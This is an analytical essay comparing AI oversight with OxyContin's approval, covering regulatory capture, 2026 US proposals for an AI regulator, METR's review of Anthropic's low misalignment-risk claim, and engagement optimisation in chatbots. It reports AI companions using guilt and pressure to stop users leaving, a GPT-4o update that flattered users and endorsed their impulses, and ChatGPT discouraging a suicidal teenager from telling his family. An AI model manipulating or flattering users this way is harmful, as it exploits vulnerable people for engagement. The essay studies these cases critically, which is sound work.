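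*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* notes that drug makers declare a product safe only within a certain scope. The sentence in OxyContin's label had no such scope. A general-purpose model has no natural scope, so a regulator would have to make the developer state one.

Approving a product now and studying it later is a poor substitute for studying it before approval. Companies had promised 85 further studies of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those promises, by a count that Carpenter and Ezell cite.

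### How much influence do AI companies have?

Most evidence on industry influence over AI policy comes from asking insiders or reading the news, and both methods have clear limits. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. Experts in 15 of the interviews mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss and how they frame them. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academia in ten and companies' control of information in nine. Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the danger that opponents of licensing emphasise.

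Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample was not random and excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviews also took place before any country in the study was enforcing rules on such systems. This makes them much better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of how often companies succeed.

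Birhane and colleagues reached a more alarming conclusion, calling the situation an emergency. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. However, 25 of the articles came from a collection the researchers had built specifically of articles about capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the Reuters reports, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively.

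The labels were also hard to apply. Two people read each article independently, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles they had no mechanism in common. They settled their differences by discussion, so other readers might not arrive at the same count. The list of mechanisms includes conduct that may be objectionable without changing any regulation, such as exaggerating what a technology can do. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, most of the 249 instances would be attempts at influence, not proof of capture. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure the extent of capture or its causes.

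Some moves between government and AI companies are well documented. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, that would have covered the company. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then leader of the US Senate, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Companies also have influence within government. AI companies have helped fund technical staff in Congress, and four of the ten revolving-door cases that Birhane and colleagues counted involved officials who still had a stake in a company while in office.

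None of these moves proves misconduct, and Wei's interviewees disagreed about how much the revolving door matters in AI so far. One expected the problem to get much worse once an agency's reading of a single line could decide whether a company succeeds or fails. Wright had that kind of power over OxyContin's label. The people in the AI examples mostly influenced laws, so their cases are weak evidence of how someone reviewing a particular model would behave. Strict limits on later jobs would also have a serious drawback in AI, because so few experts have no ties to the industry.

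### Washington's dispute over a regulator

In the spring of 2026, some officials in the Trump administration compared their plans for overseeing frontier AI to an "FDA for AI". The order Donald Trump signed on 2 June is much weaker. It asks developers to give the government early access to their most powerful models and includes a clause against mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, as the lobbying firm BGR reported in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

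The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some details may need to stay secret for security. But outsiders can't point out a missing test if they don't know what the government tests for, and a missing test was a problem in OxyContin's approval.

Trump has also objected to stronger oversight. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis, a law professor, opposes a new agency for a different reason. He argues that since a Supreme Court ruling in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, so the president could fire whoever ran an AI regulator. He applies this argument to three proposals: Senator Bernie Sanders's cabinet agency, Senator John Thune's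 office with the power to block a release, and a Treasury plan for an industry body that reports to a Treasury official.

Gadinis is right that improper pressure can come from sources other than industry. In a partial parallel, the Justice Department brought a narrower case against Purdue than its prosecutors wanted. He proposes instead that a body outside government write a standard and that independent auditors check that companies follow it. His model is accounting, where the board that sets international standards separated in 2001 from the profession that paid for it, and its members gave up their ties to firms. Auditors could catch a company that skipped a required test, but they could not stop a release unless a government gave them that power.

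The Treasury plan resembles one that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

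The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* supports the general idea but warns about the funding. It compares companies paying for their own evaluators to banks paying for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes that only money from outside the industry pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies could pay for shared testing equipment. This would have ruled out the paid meetings at which drug companies discussed opioid trial methods with FDA staff. The paper also calls for guaranteed access to models. Companies currently grant that access one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

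In November Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a law in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

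Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as frontier AI, and Sacks argued that this threshold would eventually cover much smaller companies (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). This is a reasonable objection to a fixed threshold, because computing power tends to get cheaper. But it does not show capture, since Congress has not adopted the plan and parts of it would restrict Anthropic as much as anyone. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argues more usefully that the government should regulate AI but should not leave the design of the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI.

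Sacks prefers product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker, to an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). OxyContin is a discouraging precedent for relying on the courts alone, because Purdue's first guilty plea came eleven years after the drug's launch. Liability can give a company more reason to be careful, but it did not correct OxyContin's misleading label in time.

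### Four questions for a safety claim

Anthropic has claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR, an independent evaluator, published a review of this claim in October. The questions that expose the weakness of the sentence in OxyContin's label are also useful for assessing Anthropic's claim.

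| Question | OxyContin's sentence | Anthropic's claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who wrote it? | Disputed: Purdue says the FDA did | Anthropic |
| What evidence supported it? | Studies of other drugs, none of OxyContin | Anthropic's own risk report |
| Who might rely on it? | Doctors and their patients | Customers, officials and the public |
| What could force a revision? | The FDA, which acted after five and a half years | No federal approval depends on it |

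Anthropic's claim does better than the OxyContin label's on authorship and evidence. We know who made it, and METR, an outside organisation, examined the reasons for it and published its doubts within months. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

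METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic's claim that the risk is low matters as much as the agreement. If the risk is low mainly because the models cannot yet do enough damage, a more capable model could make the claim false even if nothing else changed. The sentence on OxyContin's label likewise depended on the tablet staying whole. Readers of Anthropic's claim need to know which limits on the models' abilities it depends on.

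METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version were in a similar position to doctors in 1996, who had not seen the FDA's medical review. Anthropic may have good reasons to keep some examples private. METR's approach is a sensible compromise, because an outside reviewer can report whether the withheld examples strengthen or weaken the company's case without publishing them.

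Current oversight is weakest at getting claims revised. METR cannot make Anthropic withdraw or change the claim, and Trump's order does not create a federal licence that could depend on it. California requires the largest developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, but only after something has gone wrong. A regulator could instead require the company to list the capabilities that its models must lack for the claim to hold. The claim would then lapse as soon as a test found one of those capabilities in a new model, and the company would have to make its case again before releasing that model.

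## Are products built to hold attention like OxyContin?

Purdue earned more when doctors prescribed more OxyContin. Critics of social media and chatbots see a similar incentive in engagement optimization, which means designing or training a product to increase the time people spend on it or how often they return. Their argument has four steps:

1. The company earns more when people use the product more.
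2. Heavy use harms some of those people.
3. The company can see the harm in its own data.
4. It reassures the public anyway.

Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist, has criticised both Purdue's marketing and products built to hold attention. Her book *Dopamine Nation* (2021) calls the smartphone a modern hypodermic needle. On 10 February 2026 she testified for the plaintiff in a Los Angeles trial of Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube. Fox Business' *Stanford psychiatrist testifies in California trial* reports that she likened the apps to a drug and said that endless feeds and personalised recommendations "drugif[y] human connection". In press accounts, she compares the apps with addictive drugs in general, not with opioids. Scientific American's *Jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent in landmark social media addiction case* notes that the plaintiff's lawyers' arguments were closer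 to those used against tobacco companies in the 1990s.

### Does more use bring in more money?

Social media companies earn more when people spend more time on their products, because they sell advertising. The incentive is less clear for chatbots, because a subscriber pays the same for ten minutes a day as for ten hours, and the company pays for the computing power behind every reply. But subscribers who use a chatbot regularly are less likely to cancel, and some apps also show advertisements or sell extras.

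The incentive is probably strongest for AI companions, chatbots designed for an ongoing personal relationship with the user. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when someone tries to leave. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user in 200 short chats on each of six apps. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers classified the app's reply.

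On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user talking, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. None of the replies on the sixth app, Flourish, did this. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and at the time it had no advertisements or paid extras. That fits the argument about money, but Flourish is only one app, and Chai had the lowest share of the other five even though it showed advertisements. The audit also does not show whether anyone designed these replies; a model could have learned them from romantic fiction.

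The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion built for the study, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. In a separate experiment, other people read the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to "goodbye" | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
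| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complaint about an unanswered question | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claim to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages. The time people spent rose about sixfold, to just over a minute and a half. Many of the extra messages were attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to go. Curiosity and anger explained why people stayed, but enjoyment did not.

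Hinting at one more thing to say is the most worrying tactic, because it kept people longest and made them no more likely to want to quit the app than a neutral farewell did, so a company that used it would lose few customers. Still, a delay of a minute or two is far from addiction, and users said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of the real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues checked.

### Does heavy use harm people?

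Some people describe their own chatbot use as addictive. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), presented at CHI, a conference on how people use computers, analysed 334 Reddit entries by such people. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, more than half described preoccupation with the chatbot, and about a third described it interfering with other parts of life. In about 23%, the writer had tried to cut down and failed, and in 19%, the writer felt bad when they couldn't use it.

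The researchers classed 125 cases as escapist role-play in invented worlds, more than the 86 they classed as emotional attachment to a chatbot. They classed another 13 as compulsive question-asking. Some users blamed the products' design. For example, when a user tries to delete a Character.AI account, a message warns that they will lose "the love that we shared".

The study is good evidence that such people exist, but it cannot show how common they are, because the researchers searched for words like "addiction" and "hooked". It also cannot separate the chatbot's effect from problems people already had. Loneliness came up often among those attached to a companion, and some role-players had struggled with excessive daydreaming before they found chatbots. Shen and colleagues cite critics who doubt that the evidence of harm justifies calling this an addiction. It is not a clinical diagnosis,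 as UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* acknowledges.

OpenAI has better data because it worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to survey more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and follow 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may use ChatGPT more. Either way, OpenAI had a reason to watch its heaviest users closely.

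### What did OpenAI see in its own data?

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model by scoring its answers on several signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a signal. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

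The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its release checks didn't test for flattery. OpenAI trusted the users' ratings and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the trial were also more likely to come back to the new version every day, a result that OpenAI's account leaves out. The head of ChatGPT and his team already treated daily and weekly return rates as an important measure, so a harmful change looked like a success by that measure.

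As with OxyContin's approval, a specialist's unease did not lead to a test. Anthropic had built a test for flattery in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one. But nothing in either account suggests that OpenAI knew the update was hurting people when it released it. Psychiatric Times' *Misguided Values of AI Companies and the Consequences for Patients* (2025) goes too far in calling flattery a core feature that companies built in deliberately. The record of the update is consistent with OpenAI measuring approval and getting more of it than it wanted.

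OpenAI's conduct later that year is better evidence for the critics. By then it knew of the risks, and the *Times* had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions, but some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. More daily users doesn't have to mean more hours per user, and OpenAI says it tracks return rates because they show that ChatGPT is useful. But OpenAI was also making the chatbot friendlier again.

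OpenAI reassured the public more carefully than Purdue did. Sam Altman said in October that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". OpenAI also published estimates from a sample of conversations: 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. Purdue's small percentage came from a letter about other patients, whereas OpenAI examined its own users. But OpenAI has 800 million users a week, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

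### The California verdict

The Los Angeles trial tested the argument against social media. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, said she became addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this worsened her mental health. In March 2026 the jury found that both companies were negligent and that this was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

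The companies disputed the word "addiction". Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that he did not think people could be clinically addicted to social media (PBS NewsHour's *Instagram chief says he does not believe people can get clinically addicted* (2026)). The day before, Lembke had testified that Meta had discussed the same thing in internal documents under the name "Problematic Internet Use". This testimony is weaker evidence of deception than the evidence against Purdue, which taught its sales supervisors a false comparison between drugs. Mosseri was giving an opinion on a diagnosis that experts still dispute.

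Meta's main public answer is that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Evidence at the trial partly supported this. *Defense Pushes Back on Plaintiff's Addiction Narrative in Landmark Social Media Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that a former therapist of KGM's attributed her difficulties to a mix of circumstances, not to social media alone. YouTube cited data showing that she spent limited time on it each day. The jury did not need to find a sole cause, and its verdict concerns one person. For OxyContin, economists could compare overdose deaths across states, but nobody has evidence that strong for chatbots.

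Unlike OxyContin, social media also carries speech. American law generally shields online companies from liability for what their users post, so KGM's lawyers challenged features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. Those features are hard to separate from the content, since an endless feed holds people's attention only if it contains something to read or watch. Chatbots complicate this further because the company's own product generates the text.

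### Where the comparison with a drug fails

Opioids, unlike chatbots, cause physical dependence and can stop a person's breathing in an overdose. The withdrawal that Shen and colleagues describe is mostly emotional, although one user reported chest pain. People have died after long conversations with ChatGPT, but the danger came partly from what it wrote. For instance, it discouraged one suicidal teenager from telling his family. Limiting hours of use would not have made those replies safe.

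Purdue had to persuade doctors to prescribe OxyContin, but people use chatbots without a prescription. A chatbot's maker therefore has no prescriber to mislead, but there is also no prescriber who might notice that someone is using it too much.

Software is much easier to correct. OpenAI withdrew its April update within days, while the sentence about delayed absorption stayed on OxyContin's label for five and a half years. But a company can undo an improvement just as fast. The version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering, according to Altman, and hundreds of millions of people went back to using it.

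### When software sold OxyContin

The comparison is literal in the case of Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that gave doctors free software for keeping medical records and made money partly from drug companies. The company accepted nearly $1 million to build an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2020 statement, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The department did not name the client, but Purdue admitted to the scheme when it pleaded guilty that November, according to *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont.

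Practice Fusion admitted the details in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020). The two companies first discussed software to screen patients for a history of substance abuse, then dropped that idea for one that would increase sales. Practice Fusion estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it in person.

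The finished alert asked doctors to record a patient's pain, prompted a longer questionnaire if the pain persisted, and then offered a menu of treatments. Purdue's marketers had asked for the menu to include extended-release opioids. It listed opioids as equal to physical therapy or ordinary painkillers, even for patients who had never taken an opioid. Staff at both companies had read new federal guidelines advising doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain, but they left that advice out of the alert.

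The alert ran from July 2016 to the spring of 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. Doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. Differences between the two groups' patients could explain some of that gap, but Practice Fusion accepted in the agreement that the alert had led to additional prescriptions. In December 2016, the company had found in its own analysis that these drugs were the least effective of the treatments it compared, with only 39% of patients reporting less pain.

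Doctors had no reason to suspect that a drug company's marketers had helped write the alert. Disclosure would have helped them, but it may not be enough if an AI model makes the recommendation. In one test, showing AI models a drug advertisement that was labelled as advertising raised the rate at which they chose the drug from 35% to 47.6%. A patient or doctor who saw only the model's answer might never learn that there had been an advertisement. A stronger safeguard may be approval by an independent body, which Practice Fusion's agreement with prosecutors required before the company could use any sponsored alert.

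### What do the chatbot laws cover?

The laws now in force deal mostly with harm to users. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in effect since January 2026, also requires a suicide-prevention procedure. It requires operators to suggest a break at least every three hours to users they know are minors, and it allows people harmed by a violation to sue.

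Neither law does much about the incentive to increase use. An early draft of California's bill would have barred companions from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that provision. The European Union's AI Act comes closer by banning AI that uses purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A regulator would struggle to apply that ban to a single message urging a user not to leave, which prolongs the conversation by a minute or two. It would have a stronger case if it could show how hundreds of these messages affected the same person.

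Only the company that operates a companion chatbot has the records to show how long its heaviest users spend with it and how they fare. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That will disclose a little of their data, but the reports need not cover the heaviest users' time or wellbeing. Without those figures, outsiders will find it hard to check a company's assurance that its product is safe for these users.
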